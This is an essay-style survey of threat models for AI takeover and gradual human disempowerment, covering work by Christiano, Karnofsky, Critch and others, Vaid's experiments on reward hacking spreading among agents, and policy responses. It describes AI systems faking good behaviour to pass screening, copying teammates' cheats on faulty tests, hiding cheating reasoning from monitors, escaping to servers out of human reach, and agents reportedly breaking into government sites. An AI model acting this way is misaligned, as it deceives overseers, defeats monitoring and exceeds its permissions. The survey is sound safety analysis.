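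The sudden failure Christiano describes involves AI systems that seek influence. Developers keep whichever versions of a model score best in training. A version that sought influence, for whatever purpose, would try to score well so that its developer would deploy it, and its scores would look like those of a version that was only trying to do the job. Christiano does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. They could be common, because influence is useful for many different goals. But training changes a model in small steps, so a model might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was capable enough to fake it.

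Screening could even increase the share of models that seek influence. Suppose 10 of 100 candidate models do so. A test that catches 80% of these and wrongly rejects 10% of the others leaves two influence-seekers among 83 models. But if the influence-seekers learn to recognise the test and only 5% of them fail it, nine or ten remain among about 90 models, slightly more than the original 10%.

While they were weak, these systems would be useful and well behaved. Christiano expects them to stop cooperating during a crisis, such as a war or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems fail, the disruption makes others fail, and the influence-seeking systems then have more to gain by taking control than by cooperating. He calls this a "correlated automation failure". Humans could also lose control quietly, if generals gave an order and their automated army ignored it.

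He thinks faster progress would make these problems worse, but he would still be afraid if the transition took several years. His story depends on AI being widely used, which is less likely if progress is very fast. Wide use makes an intelligence explosion unnecessary for takeover, because people give AI positions it would otherwise have to win by being far more capable than they are.

### How many copies could run

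In 2022 Holden Karnofsky argued that AI systems of roughly human ability could defeat all of humanity if they tried. He left aside why they might try. His argument depends on how many there could be. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so the computers used to train one could then run many copies.

He assumed that the first human-level model would arrive around 2036, take 10^30 calculations to train and need 10^14 calculations a second to run. The computing power that trained it could then run it for

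10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

or about 320 million years. The developer could therefore run 320 million copies for a year, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more chips and find ways to run on fewer, so there might soon be billions.

The computing power used to train AI models has grown faster than Karnofsky assumed. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that, on current trends, the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times as much as the largest of 2025. The largest models of 2025 took roughly 5 × 10^26 calculations to train, so those of 2030 would take roughly 5 × 10^29. That is half of Karnofsky's figure of 10^30 for 2036.

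Karnofsky's figure for the computing power needed to run one copy is harder to update, because nobody knows how much a human-level model would need. If the figure is right, a single developer's chips could already run tens of millions of copies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that Google DeepMind had the equivalent of 1 to 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Each H100 can in theory do about 2 × 10^15 calculations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, which would be enough for 20 copies by Karnofsky's figure.

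Because chips rarely reach their theoretical speed, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates the number of agents from the supply of the memory that AI chips need. The resulting range is 33 to 171 million agents running at once on today's best models (Epoch AI, *Economic impact of AI*). With cheap models, the number could reach nearly 2 billion (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

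| Basis of the estimate | Copies running at once |
|---|---|
| Computing power that trained one human-level model, 2036 | 320 million |
| Google DeepMind's chips at the end of 2025, at Karnofsky's cost per copy | 20–50 million |
| Memory shipped worldwide from 2025 through 2027, best models | 33–171 million |
| The same memory, cheap models | Up to nearly 2 billion |

An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, so 33 million agents could work as many hours as 139 million people with 40-hour jobs. The agents may also work faster than people. *Counting AGIs* quotes Amodei as expecting powerful AI to work at 10 to 100 times human speed.

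All these figures are upper limits, since developers also need chips for training and experiments. The memory estimates also cover the whole world, whereas Karnofsky's 320 million copies belonged to one developer. Current models fall further short of his scenario in ability than in number. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November none of six leading models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees. Karnofsky's argument about numbers has held up well, but if a hundred million agents cannot reliably do an employee's job, they would also be poor at planning a revolt.

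Karnofsky expects AI systems that wanted power to behave well until they had a real chance of winning, as people often do under a government they hate. Because people could switch off their servers, the AI systems would first need servers out of human reach, perhaps with the help of human allies. He doubts that running only a few AI systems would be safe, because one that escaped could copy itself onto the unused chips.

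### Failure without a culprit

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch tells stories in which AI destroys humanity though no single system or person is to blame. In one, companies adopt AI managers to keep up with competitors. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, until together they can mine, build and manufacture without anyone else. Their goods are so cheap that nobody can show a court any harm. By the time people realise that the companies' aims threaten human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. Production gradually uses up the farmland, water and air that people need.

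Critch retells the story with AI replacing engineers before managers, then with banks automating to avoid falling behind, and the ending is the same each time. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and that person hurries to rejoin them. Aligning or shutting down one company's AI would likewise change little, because competitors would carry on.

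In Christiano's influence-seeker scenario and Karnofsky's rebellion scenario, AI systems seek power, and better alignment would stop them. In Critch's scenario, no system has to seek power or conspire, because ordinary trade coordinates them. Critch therefore wants to reduce competitive pressure as well as align each system.

His story still works only if something is wrong with the companies' goals. As Greenblatt argued, a company can let AI make its decisions and still serve its shareholders, and those shareholders also need breathable air. Each company might still pollute if it kept the gains while everyone shared the harm. But governments have sometimes solved such problems, as when they phased out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

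### Four shared premises

The arguments share four premises:

1. Institutions use AI widely, in positions that matter.
2. Many of the systems have the same flaws.
3. People do not detect the flaws in time, or do not act on what they find.
4. The systems have some way of acting together.

In Critch's story, competitive pressure and trade can lead to AI systems taking control even if the systems have no common flaws or plan. Each premise needs its own evidence because, as Sienicki and Sienicki warn, support for one step towards catastrophe is not support for the whole path.

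Wide use of AI is already partly a reality, at AI companies and in the US military. But people still pilot most military drones, and the Pentagon managed to replace Claude. Switching AI off will get harder as institutions come to depend on it.

Copies of one model have the same flaws, and models from different developers share many too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study of twelve models on 224 programming problems. Different models failed the same tests far more often than they would by chance, and taking a majority vote among five models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors were independent. For example, if each model got 10% of problems wrong, the vote would be wrong 0.9% of the time with independent errors, but more than 5% of the time with less than half that improvement.

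*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 across 568 questions. This is weaker evidence of similar reasoning than it looks, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. If two people independently picked random probabilities between 40% and 60% for events that happened half the time, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.99.

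*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites more direct evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. However, models can make the same mistakes without having the same goals.

In a July 2026 evaluation, AI agents communicated and acted together without permission. AI agents may not need shared goals to do this. Cotra suggests that misaligned AI systems running the American and Chinese militaries might cooperate against both governments even if their goals differed. But they would have to trust each other, and either might do better by exposing the other. Systems with different goals might also fight each other after a joint takeover, though people might still never regain power.

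### Cheating that spreads among agents

AI systems could also go wrong together without any plan, by copying one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent got a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test, for example with code that returned the expected wrong answer. Agents in teams could also read their teammates' code, which an automatic checker usually labelled "accepted" or "rejected".

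| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the checker had accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had judged | 34% |

An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats also cheated. So people or their AI monitors can detect a fault and still fail to stop it from spreading.

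Cheating sometimes carried over to new work. Agents were given a second problem in the same conversation, this time without seeing any teammates' work. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had seen no teammates' work on the first. The difference almost disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

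Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. In networks where honest agents stayed silent, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. Where they posted warnings, it reached only 12%. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. But on the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

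These experiments are good evidence that misbehaviour can spread through ordinary teamwork, but weak evidence that AI systems would join a revolt. Agents learned from a teammate's cheat how to pass a test that no correct code could pass, and the cheat spread most when the checker had approved it. This is closer to Christiano's slow failure, in which AI pursues a measurable target, than to his sudden one.

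The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Other Claude models may behave differently. Vaid cites an experiment in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Whether early failures would protect people

Slow deployment should expose many faults while the damage they do is still small. An agent that steals from one company does limited harm and gives every other company a reason to check its own agents. Karnofsky also expects some warning signs, but he points out that revolutions have them too and can still break out quickly once people see a chance of winning. The comparison is imperfect because revolutions divide people, while nearly everyone would have a reason to unite against an AI takeover.

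AI systems from different developers might also check one another. An agent that reports faults as reliably as Claude Opus 5.5 did could be valuable in a team of less careful agents if it warned them early enough. In one of Vaid's experiments, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when the teammate's cheat had no label, but 82% did when the checker had already accepted the teammate's cheat.

Shared errors make such checks less reliable. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites findings that models make more similar errors as they become more capable, and that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that when similar systems all make the same mistake, an operator can take it for genuine agreement.

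Karnofsky adds that a balance of power between companies would not help people if the companies' AI systems sided with one another. But a plot among many different systems would be fragile because, like human coup plotters, they would risk exposure each time they approached another system, whereas copies of one model might be able to predict one another's answers. Using several developers' models may therefore protect better against a conspiracy than against a mistake all the models make.

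Early failures would also prompt repairs, and some repairs work well. Vaid recommends that a system accept code only after it passes hidden tests, which would remove much of the reward for cheating. Penalising misbehaviour during training is riskier, because it may teach a model to hide what it does. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor checked models' written reasoning for signs of cheating. When the researchers trained the models heavily to avoid being flagged, the models kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intention. In later work, models learned to hide misbehaviour even when training penalised only their final actions, and they also did so on new tasks.

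Suppose a model cheats on 10% of tasks and its developer's monitor catches nine tenths of the cheating. After the developer trains the model against the monitor, the model cheats on only 4% of tasks, but the monitor catches only a quarter of that cheating. Detected cheating has fallen from 9% of tasks to 1%, while undetected cheating has risen from 1% to 3%. The developer could avoid this by never using the monitor in training, but would then need another way to correct the cheating the monitor catches.

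Repairs made in good faith can also leave people overconfident, because they fix only the faults that someone has seen. Christiano worries that if developers are good at stopping small failures, there may be no medium-sized failures to persuade governments to pay for expensive precautions.

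## Whether slower change leaves time to respond

One objection to every route described so far is that, without a rapid intelligence explosion, people will see trouble coming and act. If AI took twenty years to change who holds power, Americans would elect a president five times over that period, and they could also strike, sue and pass laws. The objection succeeds only if people notice the trouble early enough and still have the power to do something about it.

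### Slow adoption

The fullest case that slower change leaves time to respond is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. Researchers have to invent a method, companies have to build products with it, and organisations then have to rearrange themselves around those products. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because their owners had to learn to redesign whole buildings around it.

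Adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 ways institutions use predictions about individuals, such as who might commit a crime, to make decisions about them, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. A more complex tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Even popular products take time to change how people work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5% of working hours.

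That figure is now old, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, restate their main point that many steps separate a more capable model from its effects on society, and that people can intervene at each step. They think this would hold even if AI began to improve itself. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, is a little more cautious, saying that the framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. Nothing breaks it on the slower routes, so the argument should be strongest there.

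They also doubt that competition always leads companies to neglect safety. Steamboat companies, mines, meatpackers and airlines once did, but stopped when regulators made them bear the cost. Among companies developing self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and did best, while Cruise lost its licence and fell behind.

Most of these examples concern products that fail. A car that crashes angers its buyer and draws regulators' attention, but a president's robot guards would be dangerous when they worked as intended. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to keep people in control because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using. That incentive gives no protection against AI that does exactly what its owner wants, or against AI managers that are better at the job than people.

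"AI as Normal Technology" leaves out military AI, and with it most of the case for robot coups. It lists mass surveillance, concentration of power and democratic backsliding among the risks of normal AI, and says these matter more than catastrophic misalignment if its view of AI is right. It also says such harms are unlikely to be existential, but gives little argument for this. It therefore disagrees with people who fear the slower routes mainly about how severe the damage would be.

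Social media is the hardest case for their optimism, as they acknowledge. Regulators were slow to act, and researchers still disagree about how much harm the recommendation algorithms do. A slow loss of influence, unlike a plane crash, has no date or identifiable cause. *AI is not normal technology* makes the further objection that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, that would not show that AI will keep resembling earlier technologies.

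### Backlash

Jedlička criticises gradual scenarios for describing societies that slide towards disaster with almost no opposition. He thinks several social mechanisms would interrupt or redirect the slide.

People act on their beliefs about AI even when those beliefs are false. Depositors who wrongly expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Workers might likewise turn against AI because they blame it for layoffs caused by bad management. Shared beliefs can then lead to organised movements. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and income depend on the technology, facing "anti-AI radicals" who have lost work or independence because of it. Skilled professionals may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. Hollywood's writers, for example, struck for nearly five months in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI.

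Countries would diverge because their institutions differ. The European Union may protect displaced workers better than the United States, and China can control both AI and public debate about it more tightly, so people might lose influence in one country and keep it in another. Early choices can also constrain later ones, as when an 1846 British law settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks. People may become attached to AI companions and defend them, or they may resent AI that restricts their freedom and rebel against it, a response psychologists call reactance.

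Jedlička calls one possible result a "social singularity", in which people's reactions to the AI they expect become strong enough to redirect its development, perhaps before that AI exists. Predicting a technological singularity could then prevent it. Calls from AI companies' leaders for a slower pace may be an early sign of this, though the companies have continued to release stronger models.

His criticism makes a smooth decline less plausible, but it doesn't show that the resistance would win. The Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the mills kept their machines. Jedlička accepts that such revolts often had only short-lived effects, and that suppressing an uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades. AI could make suppression easier. Beraja and colleagues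 found that local unrest in China led police to buy more facial recognition.

Several of his mechanisms could also make matters worse. People who love their AI companions might campaign for AI's legal rights, and a country that made poor early choices might be unable to undo them. He says events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out. By then, the side that owned the machines might be much stronger than it is today.

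### Why a warning may come too late

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma about controlling technology. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes his summary of the problem while a technology is new: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the technology's harm is clear, people have built their businesses and habits around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

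For example, a government could easily require an insurer to keep its human managers while they still work there, but it has no evidence yet that losing them would matter. By the time it has that evidence, perhaps twenty years later, there may be no experienced managers left to hire.

In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling describe other obstacles Collingridge identified. Competitors can become so absorbed in improving one technology that they stop looking for alternatives. Experts who work for a technology's owners tend to be too optimistic about it. Large projects that take years to build are expensive to correct. Collingridge recommended keeping several options open and preferring decisions that are cheap to reverse.

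The dilemma is often less severe than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, finds that governments have managed dangerous technologies well when a new product caused a familiar kind of harm, such as air pollution. They have also done well with civil aviation and nuclear power, where a few competent organisations run the equipment and everybody fears an accident. They have had more trouble where the harm depends on how people respond to a technology, as with smartphones, or where the technology is hard to define. The article puts AI in this last group.

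Governments could guard against some of the slower routes more easily than others. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and hardly anyone wants those models to rebel or to be secretly loyal to an executive. Governments could therefore require precautions in training, much as they do in aircraft design. They would find it much harder to supervise thousands of organisations that each hand over a little more work to AI. Each organisation benefits immediately from automating, while the harms come later and fall on everyone. An organisation that holds back may also lose to competitors that automate.

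The harm from past technologies mostly left people able to respond. Smog made people in Los Angeles ill, but it did not take away their votes or jobs, so they could press for cleaner cars for as long as it took. If AI replaced workers, officials and soldiers, people would lose some of their means of objecting while they were still deciding how to respond.

Suppose the strength of public opposition equals the share of people who object multiplied by the share of their original power they still have, and that reform requires a strength of 40%. At first 10% of people object, and that share rises by five percentage points a year.

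| Year | Share who object | Strength if people lose 5% of their original power a year | Strength if they lose 2.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 30% | 24% | 27% |
| 8 | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| 12 | 70% | 28% | 49% |
| 16 | 90% | 18% | 54% |

With the faster loss, opposition never rises much above 30%, even though nearly everyone eventually objects. With the slower loss, reform succeeds in year 8.

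But slower change helps only if the response does not slow down with it. The last column assumes that concern grows just as quickly when AI spreads half as fast. If people object only once they feel the effects, concern will also grow half as fast. Opposition will then peak at about 30% again, in year 18 instead of year 9, and reform will still fail.

Some responses would not slow down if AI progress did. Researchers can study a danger before it arrives, and a court case takes about as long whether AI advances quickly or slowly. In Jedlička's social singularity, people react to what they expect instead of waiting for the harm, which would also help. Acting early also had clear benefits in Sytsma's simulations of economic rivalry.

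*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* is more pessimistic. In its simulation, people's ability to govern falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years. Safeguards such as formal ways to contest AI decisions delay this to 25 to 35 years but do not prevent it. The result depends on assuming that institutions treat human judgment as a cost and keep cutting it, which is the point in dispute. The paper's remedies are more useful than its time estimates. It proposes constitutionally protecting budgets for preventing long-term problems and reserving some important decisions for people so that they stay in practice.

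### What people did in 2025 and 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided local ballot measures on data centres. CNBC counted 41, and voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them. These were defeats for some of the richest companies in the world, which need land, electricity and permits that local governments can refuse.

Opponents of data centres mostly complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution, which are side effects of AI. A shortage of data centres could still slow any route that needs vast numbers of AI workers, including Davidson's economic one. But companies can build elsewhere, and a president who wanted loyal AI officials would need far fewer chips than a country trying to outgrow the rest of the world. Towns may also stop objecting to AI once they get cheaper electricity and cleaner air.

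California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at the most capable models. California's took effect in January 2026, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027. California requires developers to publish safety frameworks and protects whistleblowers. New York gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

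These laws could help with two of the routes. Incident reports could reveal misaligned AI before it became powerful, and an auditor or employee might discover a secret loyalty. But the penalties are small. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue.

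The laws hardly affect the other routes. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy property worth more than $1 billion, in a single incident. The economy could gradually stop needing people without any such incident. A safety framework also would not stop a government from using a safe model to watch its citizens.

The federal response was weaker. Leading AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at a White House lunch on 29 September 2026. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, explains that the commitment encourages companies to adopt internal controls, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions and hire an outside auditor. The auditor reports to a committee that Mark Zuckerberg described as each company's own board. No public authority receives the reports or can punish a company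 that breaks the commitment.

The signing followed several of the kind of failures that should alert people to misaligned AI. OpenAI's agents had broken into the platform Hugging Face and accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the financial regulator. OpenAI didn't notice the intrusions into the government sites, and outside researchers found them. Another of its agents had entered an Australian health portal in June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September through a public mailbox, according to Görgen.

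So early failures did prompt a response, but one that left the companies to supervise themselves. The commitment might reduce accidents if the companies keep it. It does nothing to stop a president who wants AI to obey him personally, and President Trump was one of the signatories. An agreement between a head of government and AI companies is also unlikely to stop them from joining forces, which nonplus ranks among the likeliest routes to rule by a few people.

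The public is more worried than these policies suggest. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only about one in ten were more excited than concerned. That gives politicians a reason to act, but it doesn't settle what they should do. Someone who worries about losing his job may be content with a generous state payment, which would leave him as dependent as the voters in Hadshar's scenario. People also keep using products that worry them. In November, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) described people's adoption of generative AI as so normal that it was boring.

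Two years of quick reactions suggest that the public will not stay passive. But most of those reactions were to harms that people could already see or accidents they could easily imagine. The routes to lock-in or takeover that work through dependence, lost bargaining power and narrowing values have prompted little legislation so far.

### How people ended slavery

People have sometimes overturned systems that looked permanent. In 1780 slavery was legal in most of the Americas, and powerful people had grown rich from it. By 1888, when Brazil abolished slavery, it was illegal throughout the hemisphere.

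Reformers and enslaved people used several kinds of power against slavery. In 1792 almost 400,000 people in Britain signed petitions against the slave trade, and many families stopped buying West Indian sugar. In Haiti, enslaved people who greatly outnumbered their owners rebelled in 1791, defeated French, British and Spanish forces, and founded an independent state in 1804. A revolt by tens of thousands of people in Jamaica in the winter of 1831 helped persuade Parliament that keeping slavery would be dangerous. During the American Civil War, enslaved people deserted the plantations that supplied the Confederacy, and about 180,000 Black soldiers fought for the Union.

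Automation would weaken most of these ways of resisting people in power. Plantation owners could not replace everyone who fled or rebelled, but the owner of a robot workforce would not depend on workers who could do either. Boycotts would fail if sellers no longer needed the boycotters' money. A revolt against machines that never tire or change sides would be much harder to win, and rulers with a robot army would not need to recruit soldiers from the population they were suppressing.

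Votes and moral arguments might keep their influence longer. People with power sometimes act for people who have none. Most British people who petitioned for abolition had little to gain from it, and most enslaved people had no vote. But abolitionists had hundreds of members of Parliament to persuade and could begin with the few who were sympathetic. If three people controlled a country's machines, and each independently had a 10% chance of being open to such an appeal, there would be a 73% chance that none of them was.

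Pressure from abroad could also still work after automation. Britain used its navy and treaties to suppress other countries' slave trades for decades. People who had lost power in one country might likewise get help from a country whose people still had it, provided that automation had spread unevenly and the first country could not keep outsiders out.

The British Parliament ended slavery partly by paying slave-owners. Under the Act of 1833, the government gave them £20 million, about 40% of its yearly spending, and gave the people they had enslaved nothing. It could afford this because slave-owners held only a small part of the nation's wealth. If the owners of AI came to hold nearly all of a nation's wealth, the public would have little to offer them in return for giving up control.
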